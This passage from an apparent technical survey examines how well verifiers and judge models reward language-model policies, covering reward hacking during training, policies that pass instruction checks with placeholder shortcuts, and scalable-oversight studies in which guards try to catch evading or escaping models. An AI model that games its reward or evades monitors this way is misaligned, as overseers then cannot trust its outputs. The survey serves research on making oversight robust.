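A verifier's average error rate over many tasks can understate its error rate on the hard ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent on the hardest. The policy's accuracy is also lowest on hard problems, so both terms of the formula get worse as problems get harder.

A blind region also limits the gap. In Gutiérrez's model, a family of critics cannot detect a share c of wrong claims at all, and each critic independently catches a share s of the others. If anything flagged is rejected, m critics let through wrong claims at a rate of

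c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m.

Adding more critics of the same kind can reduce the share of wrong answers they accept to c, but no lower. If c is 10 percent and the policy is right 20 percent of the time, at most about 71 percent of the accepted answers will be right.

### The first measurements

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. In the main experiments, each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any judging method, though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap (the gain divided by the room left for improvement) rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, provided the model reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

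When the researchers paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's, because a better generator's errors are harder to detect ("When a policy outgrows the writer's judgement").

The benefit of filtering also depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41 percent of the time, and filtering its own answers added 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact can hardly recognise it. On 4-by-4 sudokus, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. An easy check helps only a model that can carry it out, and the smaller models apparently couldn't reliably check even these small puzzles.

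The gains also soon ran out. When models trained repeatedly on the answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Their answers also became less varied, and Song and colleagues suspect that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. We would expect this from the fourth and fifth premises when one model is both policy and judge.

### What later work changed

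Song and colleagues mostly studied models checking their own answers, and did so before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, including reasoning models, on nine benchmarks. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They measured the benefit of checking as precision minus accuracy, which they call verifier gain.

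When Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's reasoning models checked their own answers, there was almost no gain. Checking answers from other models in the same family brought a little more, and checking other families' answers brought the most. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Reasoning training seems to contribute to this. Compared with their base versions, the trained Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were better at checking other families' answers.

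Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already get much of the benefit of checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error on its first check is likely to miss it on a second. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

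Part of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding on scale is arithmetic. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 28 points for a policy that is right 30 percent of the time, but by only 7 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time. As a share of the possible improvement, the second gain is larger (66 percent against 39). Verifier gain can therefore fall while Song and colleagues' relative gap rises. But the arithmetic can't explain the higher false-positive rates, so the weakness in self-checking is probably real.

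The advantage of checking answers from other model families is harder to interpret. On average, a strong model is more capable than the models it is paired with from other families, and weaker models make errors that are easier to catch, so some of the advantage may come from the difference in ability. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment with fixed statements, choosing a different family helped very little.

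On the kind of task, the two studies mostly agree. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of knowledge. Multiplying matrices was among the tasks with smaller gains, because checking a product mostly means computing it again. (A randomised test can check large products faster, but it saves little on the 4-by-4 matrices they used.)

The finding on trivia has needed more revision. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and in most cases the gap closed with more training. A gap therefore exists for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but too rarely to recall. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final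 scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80 percent of true ones and rejected 88 percent of false ones.

The researchers made up those false scores, whereas the models being tested produced the wrong answers in Song and colleagues' trivia test. The two results are compatible because a model already finds its own wrong guesses plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that plausible errors are harder to reject. Models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. During reinforcement learning, the verifier has to judge the policy's own errors, so the size of the gap on errors that someone else made up is a poor guide to how well the verifier will do.

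Davidson and colleagues even found cases where models were worse at checking answers than at producing them. They trained models on a fact and then on a new version of it with a different answer. The models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it when asked whether it was right. A judge model like this would reward an error that it no longer makes itself.

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at checking answers. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports that 240 steps of training improved a model's reasoning without a matching improvement in its checking. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes advanced reasoning models that write good solutions but often can't tell whether those solutions are correct, so the developers trained checking as a separate skill.

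### Heavy selection depends on the highest scores

If a verifier gives graded scores, the developer also has to choose a threshold score for accepting an answer. The verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. Strict thresholds are at one end of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost nothing and both rates are near zero.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the result of very heavy selection depends on this end of the curve alone. Let k be the curve's slope where the false-positive rate is zero. Roughly, k is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top. As a developer samples more answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its chance of being correct approaches

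a·k / (a·k + 1 − a).

This is the precision formula with TPR/FPR at its value for the strictest threshold. (If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100 percent.)

An example with two judges shows why average accuracy is misleading. Each judge scores every answer 0, 5 or 10, and the policy is right 20 percent of the time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers scoring 10 | 50% | 50% |
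| Wrong answers scoring 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Correct answers scoring 5 or 10 | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers scoring 5 or 10 | 40% | 20% |
| Precision if 5 is enough | 37% | 54% |
| Precision if only 10 will do | 93% | 56% |

The judges are almost equal, at 87 and 88 percent, on a common summary measure, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one (counting ties as half). An engineer who tested them with a threshold of 5 would choose judge B, then find that stricter selection hardly helped, because B gives full marks to one wrong answer in ten.

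Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real models. Qwen3-1.7B answered grade-school mathematics problems, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters scored its answers. The two verifiers did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged with more. They also prove that, without further assumptions, results from light selection are consistent with anything from complete failure to perfect accuracy under heavy selection.

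A small trial can look reassuring even when the verifier's false positives will cap the success rate at a low level. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a developer who samples N answers and submits a random one from those that a pass/fail verifier accepts. False positives lower her success rate by at most N times the false-positive rate. Suppose 2 percent of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 95 percent of those and 1 percent of wrong ones. With five samples she succeeds 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent if the verifier accepted no wrong answers. With 500 samples she succeeds 66 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent.

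In Dorner and colleagues' setting, harder selection can lower accuracy only if, somewhere on the judge's scale, higher-scoring answers are less often correct than lower-scoring ones. Wrong answers that the judge scores highest cause most of the loss in accuracy, even if they are a tiny share of its mistakes. The same limit applies to the optimum of reinforcement learning when the reward is 1 for scores above a strict threshold and the KL penalty is close to zero.

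### Checks written before the answers

The verifiers described so far judge existing answers, but a reward writer often has to write the check before she sees any answers. She has to produce the test suite or rubric herself, and she can get it wrong just as a policy can get a program wrong. This hardly matters for sudoku, because the rules of the puzzle supply a complete check. For a program, she has to anticipate faults instead of recognising them, so she gets the full benefit of easier checking only when she judges actual outputs.

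*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much of the advantage of easy checking can disappear when the checks are written in advance. Fixed programs checked whether a policy's responses followed instructions. A separate judge model classified responses from different stages of training, and counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the checks with little content, such as a very short text or a string of placeholders. Most readers would recognise a page of placeholders at once, but the programs had no check for it. Shortcuts rose from 4.5 percent of responses to 40.1 percent over training. In a separate audit of responses that passed the checks at the end of training, 73.5 percent were shortcuts.

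Some rewards combine the two approaches. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model turned each instruction into a checklist before training, and the checklist then stayed fixed. A judge model decided whether each response met each item, and the reward was the fraction met. This raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points. The judge looked at real responses but could apply only the items on the list, so a response lost nothing for ignoring a requirement that the checklist left out.

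Outputs can also influence the judge that sees them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares fixed rules with judge models for marking mathematics. The rules often rejected correct answers, especially from stronger policies. The judge models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. A program that compares numbers may miss a correct answer in an unusual format, but a confident explanation doesn't change its result.

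### Whether the gap survives training

Developers usually test a verifier on outputs that nobody has optimized against it. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs, while training keeps changing the outputs that the verifier checks. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires a useful verifier to be accurate, need few resources to run, and withstand optimization. It argues that only formal domains, such as proof checking and games, have verifiers that meet all three conditions, and that human raters and judge models fail under enough optimization.

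In Zhou's self-play experiment, the gap shrank from about 7 points before training to about 1 point after. Making the judge commit to its own answer before judging solved the problem, but only by giving up the advantage that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

The gap can also vanish because the verifier changes. Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, so each update altered both. The model raised its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, while its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. Most reward writers can avoid this failure by keeping the judge fixed.

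*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case where the verifier remained reliable during training. The researchers adjusted a judge so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right, then used that confidence as the reward for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They could check every reward against an answer key that the judge never saw. As the policy's answers changed, the judge's confidence differed from the true accuracy by an average of about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. But each run covered only 25,600 answers, a fifth as many as the largest arithmetic runs, so a rare exploit had less chance to appear and spread.

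Claims that every judge model fails under enough optimization pressure are hard to test, because a judge that holds up in a short training run might still fail in a longer one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes keeping some verifiers out of training and using them to measure how far a policy has exploited the one that supplied its reward. But Zhou's policy also fooled judges that weren't used in its training, so held-out verifiers may underestimate the exploitation unless they rely on different evidence from the training verifier.

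## When a policy outgrows the writer's judgement

As a policy improves, the person or model that wrote its reward may lose the ability to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. An engineer needs a way to measure this problem on the policy's current outputs, because training keeps changing them. Discussions of the problem often compare the general capabilities of the reward's writer and the policy instead.

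### Three tests

A policy has probably outgrown its reviewer on a task if any of these is true of its current outputs:

1. Verdict test: the reviewer accepts wrong outputs almost as often as correct ones, so J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is close to zero.
2. Progress test: more training raises the reward but not the true quality.
3. Comparison test: given two outputs of different quality, the reviewer prefers the worse one at least half the time.

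Suppose the engineers in the coding example collect 100 correct and 100 wrong programs from the latest version of the policy. The reviewer accepts 90 of the correct programs and 85 of the wrong ones. J is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so her approval is almost no evidence that a program works.

With pass/fail verdicts, the verdict and comparison tests are equivalent. If the reviewer judges a correct program and a wrong one separately, and picks at random when her verdicts match, she prefers the wrong one with probability (1 − J)/2. This probability is 47.5 percent here and 50 percent when J is zero. The comparison test is more useful for essays and other work with no clear line between right and wrong.

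The progress test checks the written reward, which can fail while the writer's judgement is still sound. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the policy had outgrown the reward but not the judgement of the model behind the reward. That model rejected nearly all the wrong answers once it had solved the problems itself.

Quality can also stall for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics, using judge models as the reward in some runs and the correct answers in others. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5 points of accuracy with the correct answers but made no clear gain with the judges, so the problem was the judges' scores. The policy with 0.5 billion parameters made no clear gain with either reward, so a better judge might not have helped it in such short runs.

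Scores on a fixed set of outputs can't replace these tests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a specially trained judge model that did well on fixed answers. During reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and compared the judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two diverged after about 450 iterations, and the policy's accuracy then fell until training collapsed.

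Some developers build the progress test into training. *VeriFine* (2026), a system for teaching models to reason about physical tasks, uses a second judge, based on human annotations, to score the policy on a fixed set of tasks. When these scores stall while the first judge's reward keeps rising, the system collects cases that the first judge handled inconsistently or with uncertainty and uses them to improve that judge.

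Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric along with each question, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges scored the policy highest. With a weak training judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point. The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it compares the policy only with its own attempts to follow the rubric.

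A falling score on the verdict test can also mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers verifiers that check one component of a task but that developers grade on whether the whole output is right. Suppose a program checks the units in physics answers. Once the policy always gets the units right, even its wrong answers have correct units, so the program can no longer separate them from the right ones, although it checks units as well as before. The engineers should therefore compare a reviewer's verdicts with the property she is judging.

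### Outgrowing a reviewer on one task

A policy can outgrow its reviewer on one task long before it does so on another. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models skill at a task as a function of general ability. Below some level of ability, a model can't do the task at all. Above it, skill rises linearly until there is nothing left to gain. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one has more general ability, so no policy can outgrow a competent reviewer of moves in that game. On a task with more room for skill, whether the policy outgrows the reviewer depends on how steeply each one's skill rises with general ability.

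A policy can learn to exploit a reviewer's errors without being more capable than the reviewer overall, because it only needs to find outputs that the reviewer misjudges. It practises one kind of task thousands of times against a reviewer that usually stays the same. Wang's smallest policy solved a third of its problems at the start of training. By the end, a judge six times its size accepted 86 percent of its wrong answers. In another run, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

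### Better policies make less obvious errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without an answer key. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges were slightly better at accepting correct answers and much worse at rejecting wrong ones.

As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. J can't be larger than the share of wrong answers a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's answers. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems.

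Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake that stronger models make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. Stronger models tend to make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a separate judge model, the researchers confirmed that surface errors became rarer as the models improved. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the last will not catch the missing case, just as a reviewer may not notice that a tidy program ignores repeated numbers.

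Some of the drop in this example may occur because both models are Qwen models, and Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers from their own family. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. More importantly, the experiment compared different models and trained none of them, so it doesn't show how quickly one policy's errors become less obvious during training.

Using a more capable verifier had limited benefit. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two rates (correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65 percent, or a J of 0.3, as verifiers got better at solving problems. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, verifiers did worse than chance, so J was negative. When the strongest models produced the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B.

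### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

The risk in reviewing a policy depends on the share of all its outputs that are wrong and get past the reviewer. For a policy with accuracy a, this share is (1 − a) · FPR, so a better policy's lower error rate can offset a higher FPR.

The table uses the false-positive rates of 32 and 83 percent from the Qwen2.5-72B example. The accuracies are illustrative, and the last two rows assume the reviewer accepts 95 percent of correct answers.

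| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy, same tasks | Stronger policy, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer accepts | 32% | 83% | 83% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all answers | 19% | 17% | 50% |
| Caught errors, as a share of all answers | 41% | 3% | 10% |
| Answers accepted | 57% | 93% | 88% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 34% | 18% | 57% |

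On the same tasks, the developer gains by switching to the stronger policy, because twice as many answers are correct and the reviewer misses about as many errors as before. The reviewer would miss more errors only if the stronger policy's accuracy were below 77 percent.

But developers usually want a stronger policy so that they can give it harder work. If its accuracy on that work is back at 40 percent, half of its answers are wrong and get past the reviewer. The table uses the same 83 percent false-positive rate for the harder tasks because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers rejected wrong answers to it. The reviewer gets little warning, because her acceptance rate falls only from 93 percent on the familiar tasks to 88 percent on the harder ones, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong triples.

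A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by keeping a weaker policy. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

### How good the judge has to be

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of verifiers on 2,000 answers, half of them wrong, and then used five of the verifiers to train a 3-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The two most accurate, gpt-oss-20b at 94.8 percent and Qwen3-4B at 92 percent, brought clear gains. The other three had scored between 61 and 81 percent, and the paper reports that weaker verifiers may even make a policy worse. It does not give a threshold for how accurate a verifier must be before developers can safely train against it.

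Half the answers were wrong, so J here is twice the accuracy minus one, and even the worst of the five verifiers had a J of about 0.22. Under the earlier theory of random errors, a verifier with a positive J should help, so all five should have helped. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) therefore advises engineers to measure J early. But J can fall during training, as it did in Zhou's experiment, so a positive J at the start is necessary but not sufficient for success.

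The verifiers in this benchmark also received the correct answer. Without it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 94 to 76 percent. The lower figure is the starting point for developers who use a judge because they have no answer key.

Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges give a rough idea of where the change comes in rubric-based training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of frontier models on 83 percent of medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew during training with GPT-4o-mini but not with gpt-oss-120b. So on these questions, the threshold above which exploitation stops growing is between 83 and 92 percent agreement, though each judge had only one run and the judges differ in other ways.

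Policy size made little difference. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rejected share again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy did not over-optimize more.

Accurate judges can still fail the comparison test if they apply a poor rubric. On medical questions, the three frontier models compared the original model with the policy trained by the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. If the verdicts without the rubric are right, the models were still well able to judge the 7-billion-parameter policy, but the rubric was no longer good enough to judge it by.

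### The judge's quality and its lead over the policy

A judge might fail because it is poor at judging or because the policy has caught up with it. Kenton and colleagues give the second explanation for the experiment described earlier, in which a Gemini policy overtook its judge. They write that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". When they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, the policy hacked it sooner. But these changes made the judge worse at judging and also put it further behind the policy, so the result fits either explanation.

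Wang tried to separate the two by training policies against several judges. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which began at 33 percent accuracy. Each judge's pass mark was the score at which it accepted 80 percent of correct answers before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
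|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers. But judges of similar size differed widely, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model ended up accepting more wrong answers than a Qwen model less than half its size. A judge's family and training can therefore matter as much as its size.

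Wang chose two comparisons in advance, each between a better judge and a poorer judge that had a larger lead over its policy. The policy fooled the poorer judge sooner in both comparisons, and 3.5 times sooner in one. If the lead mattered most, the poorer judge should have lasted at least as long. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, how badly the policy eventually fooled the judge had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Its correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, which could be chance. Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

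Almost all of these judges were at least as large as their policies. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a poor judge even when the judge is much larger, but it leaves open what happens to a good judge once the policy is much more capable, which is the case people worry about most.

### The case that weaker supervisors can keep up

The most hopeful evidence comes from weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels to see whether it could outperform its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One common explanation, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops for reward models, is that the weak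 labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has.

A reward writer who is wrong fairly often can still end up with a policy better than her own judgement, but only if the policy doesn't learn her mistakes. The *Active-Bottleneck* paper studies a simple case in which student and teacher are linear models of the same size. The student outperforms the teacher partly because it has too few examples to copy the teacher exactly. With as many independent examples as the model has parameters, it would reproduce the teacher, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy harder toward the reward's mistakes, since the policy also produces new outputs and learns which of them the reward overrates.

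Later work in 2026 supports this caution. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that directly imitating weaker models holds a strong model back and damages abilities it already had. The paper instead extracts the difference between a better weak model and a worse one and applies it to the strong model. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, also avoid direct imitation, and their students surpass their teachers with fewer updates than in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the weak teacher only strengthens updates that a verifier already supports, so the method needs a reliable verifier. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) takes strong reward models that learned from weak ones and tests them on preferences unlike those in their training data, where the gains may not carry over. A reward model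 faces a similar shift whenever a policy trains against it.

### Help from a second strong model

Debate uses one strong model to point out the mistakes of another. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares it with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer. When the consultant chose its own answer, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers, which gives a J of about zero, so consultancy failed the verdict test. With an opponent arguing the other side, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

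The same study gave weaker evidence that debate works better than having the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but it brought little or no improvement when the judge had the same information as the debaters. More capable debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of these mixed results. It tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better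 than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself. If it had judged each answer by comparing it with its own, the only guarantee would have been a false-positive rate of at most 87.5 percent (one minus its accuracy). A critic's objection helped because the judge could check a specific claim, such as a mismatch between the proposed rule and one of the worked examples, without solving the puzzle. However, five pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, and Elasky and colleagues did not train any of the models.

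In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, debate kept the judge reliable for longer. When they weakened the judge, letting the first model answer its critic made up for much of the damage, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions made things worse, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness and the policy exploited this sooner.

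They also trained a critic with the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when its reward came from convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could recognise the errors, but the judge's response to its arguments limited its improvement. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

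Very weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered accuracy for two stronger judges by about 3 points, perhaps because stronger judges could learn more from a direct conflict. These figures come from one pair of models.

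### The case that oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues give the main quantitative counterargument. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to catch or resist the other. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden culprit, and in a coding game, the guard looks for a planted fault. In a war game, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping, and in debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven.

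From these ratings they estimated how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. With a 400-point gap in general ability between the trusted model and the final one, and the best number of steps, the chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10 percent for the coding game and 9.4 percent for the war game. Debate's higher figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would score by tossing a coin. The success rates fell further for stronger models.

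These are extrapolations from straight lines fitted to small games, and the models were instructed to evade the guard. A policy in ordinary training has no such instruction, but it gets many more attempts and a reward for each success.

The detailed results are also more encouraging than the totals. In debate and the war game, stronger models were hardly better at evading the guard, but stronger guards were better at catching them, so improving the guard helped more than the size of the gap would suggest. In the coding game, stronger models produced more working faults, but each one was no more likely to escape notice. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, perhaps because the faults planted in the coding game were often obvious, whereas a strong model's honest mistake fits naturally into the rest of its solution.

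The hopeful and pessimistic results mostly come from different conditions. Weak supervisors did well when they labelled a fixed set of examples or when a critic gave them a claim they could check. They did badly when a policy trained at length against an unchanging judge that could not check the work in detail. The second condition is more relevant to rewards, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy toward whatever the judge overrates. Developers can replace the judge with a better one as the policy improves, but no one has measured how often they would need to.

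Nearly all of these judges were language models, and people may respond differently to good arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. If this holds more widely, experiments with small judge models underestimate how much debate could help a human reviewer, although a person can read only a tiny fraction of the outputs in a training run.

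## What independent information about correctness can repair

An engineer who suspects that a policy is exploiting her reward can log every prompt, output and score, along with the policy's weights at every step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that she can't tell from this record alone whether the accepted outputs are right. She also needs some information about correctness that didn't come from the verifier.

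### Three companies with the same training record

Suppose the coding task had asked for "the second-largest number in a list", without the word "distinct", and three companies train on it with the same four tests. The first company's lists never contain repeated numbers, so a program is right whether or not it removes repeats. The second company wants [7, 7, 3] to give 3, and the third wants it to give 7. All three have the same written reward, and none of its tests contains a repeated number.

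If the companies start with the same model and the same random numbers, their policies write the same programs. These get the same scores and lead to the same update, so every later batch is the same too. Any monitor that reads only the record must therefore produce the same output for all three companies.

A monitor that alerts the second company to accepted errors will also alert the first company, which has none. If the monitor makes random choices, it is as likely to raise a false alarm at the first company as it is to detect the errors at the second.

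Knowing that errors exist doesn't help the monitor find them. If it labels the program that keeps repeats "wrong", that label is correct for the second company and incorrect for the third. Its error rates at those two companies add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time at one of them.

The record can't safely guide training either, because no single update can satisfy both the second and third companies. The second wants programs that keep repeats to become rarer without losing programs that remove them, and the third wants the reverse.

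The proof assumes that the verifier and the definition of correctness stay fixed during training, and that the verifier accepts every correct output. Without the last assumption, the monitor still fails, because it has even more possibilities to tell apart.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the company wants, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. If the prompt says "distinct", anyone who understands the word can rule out the third company. Wang and colleagues' auditor found self-praise in health answers without being told about the planted bias, because a language model already contains some information about what a good health answer looks like. The theorem is close to a truism about evidence, but it gives engineers a useful test for any remedy, which is whether it adds information that would differ between the three companies.

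### Limiting the pressure

A KL penalty adds no independent information about correctness, but it limits how much more common accepted errors can become. In an idealized version of training that starts from the reference policy, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty coefficient. The probability of accepted errors can change by at most √(KL/2).

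In the coding example, p₀ is 0.625 and wrong programs that pass start at 12.5 percent. With β = 5, the KL divergence stays below 0.075, so those programs can't exceed about 32 percent. But the best policy under such a strong penalty passes only 67 percent of the time, up from 62.5, so the company gives up most of what training could have achieved to get this protection. At β = 0.5, the bound lets the share of wrong programs that pass rise by 61 percentage points, so it offers almost no protection.

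The penalty can even increase errors. If training has made a policy more accurate than the reference, pulling it back towards the reference makes it less accurate.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also tests a penalty on how steeply the reward changes with the policy's weights. In a small simulation, the researchers scored each run twice, the second time treating the correct accepted answers as wrong and the wrong ones as correct. Changing the penalty's strength changed which of the two scores it improved, but it didn't improve both at any recorded point.

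Early stopping has a similar weakness, because the written reward doesn't show when quality peaks. Under the theorem, a signal like Mahmoud and colleagues' can find the peak on some tasks but isn't guaranteed to on others. Both remedies need almost no extra computing, but they give up some of the policy's possible improvement.

### Correcting a policy with audited labels

An engineer may sometimes be able to audit an accepted output, which reveals whether it is correct. If she trains the policy to produce fewer of the wrong outputs that audits find, correct outputs can become rarer too, because both depend on the same weights.

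Their solution uses the fact that every accepted output is either correct or wrong. Let p be the probability of acceptance and h the probability of an accepted error, so p − h is the probability of a correct output. Ordinary training follows ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. The corrected version follows

∇p − λ · P∇h,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes any part of ∇h that lies along ∇p. The correction then has no immediate effect on p, so whatever probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs. Accepted errors actually become rarer when the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward, that is, when λ‖P∇h‖² is greater than ∇h · ∇p.

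The guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the policy makes. In practice, the engineer can audit a random sample and weight the errors she finds. If she audits a quarter of accepted outputs, she counts each error four times, which gives the right direction on average but with more noise. The guarantee does not cover kinds of output she never audits.

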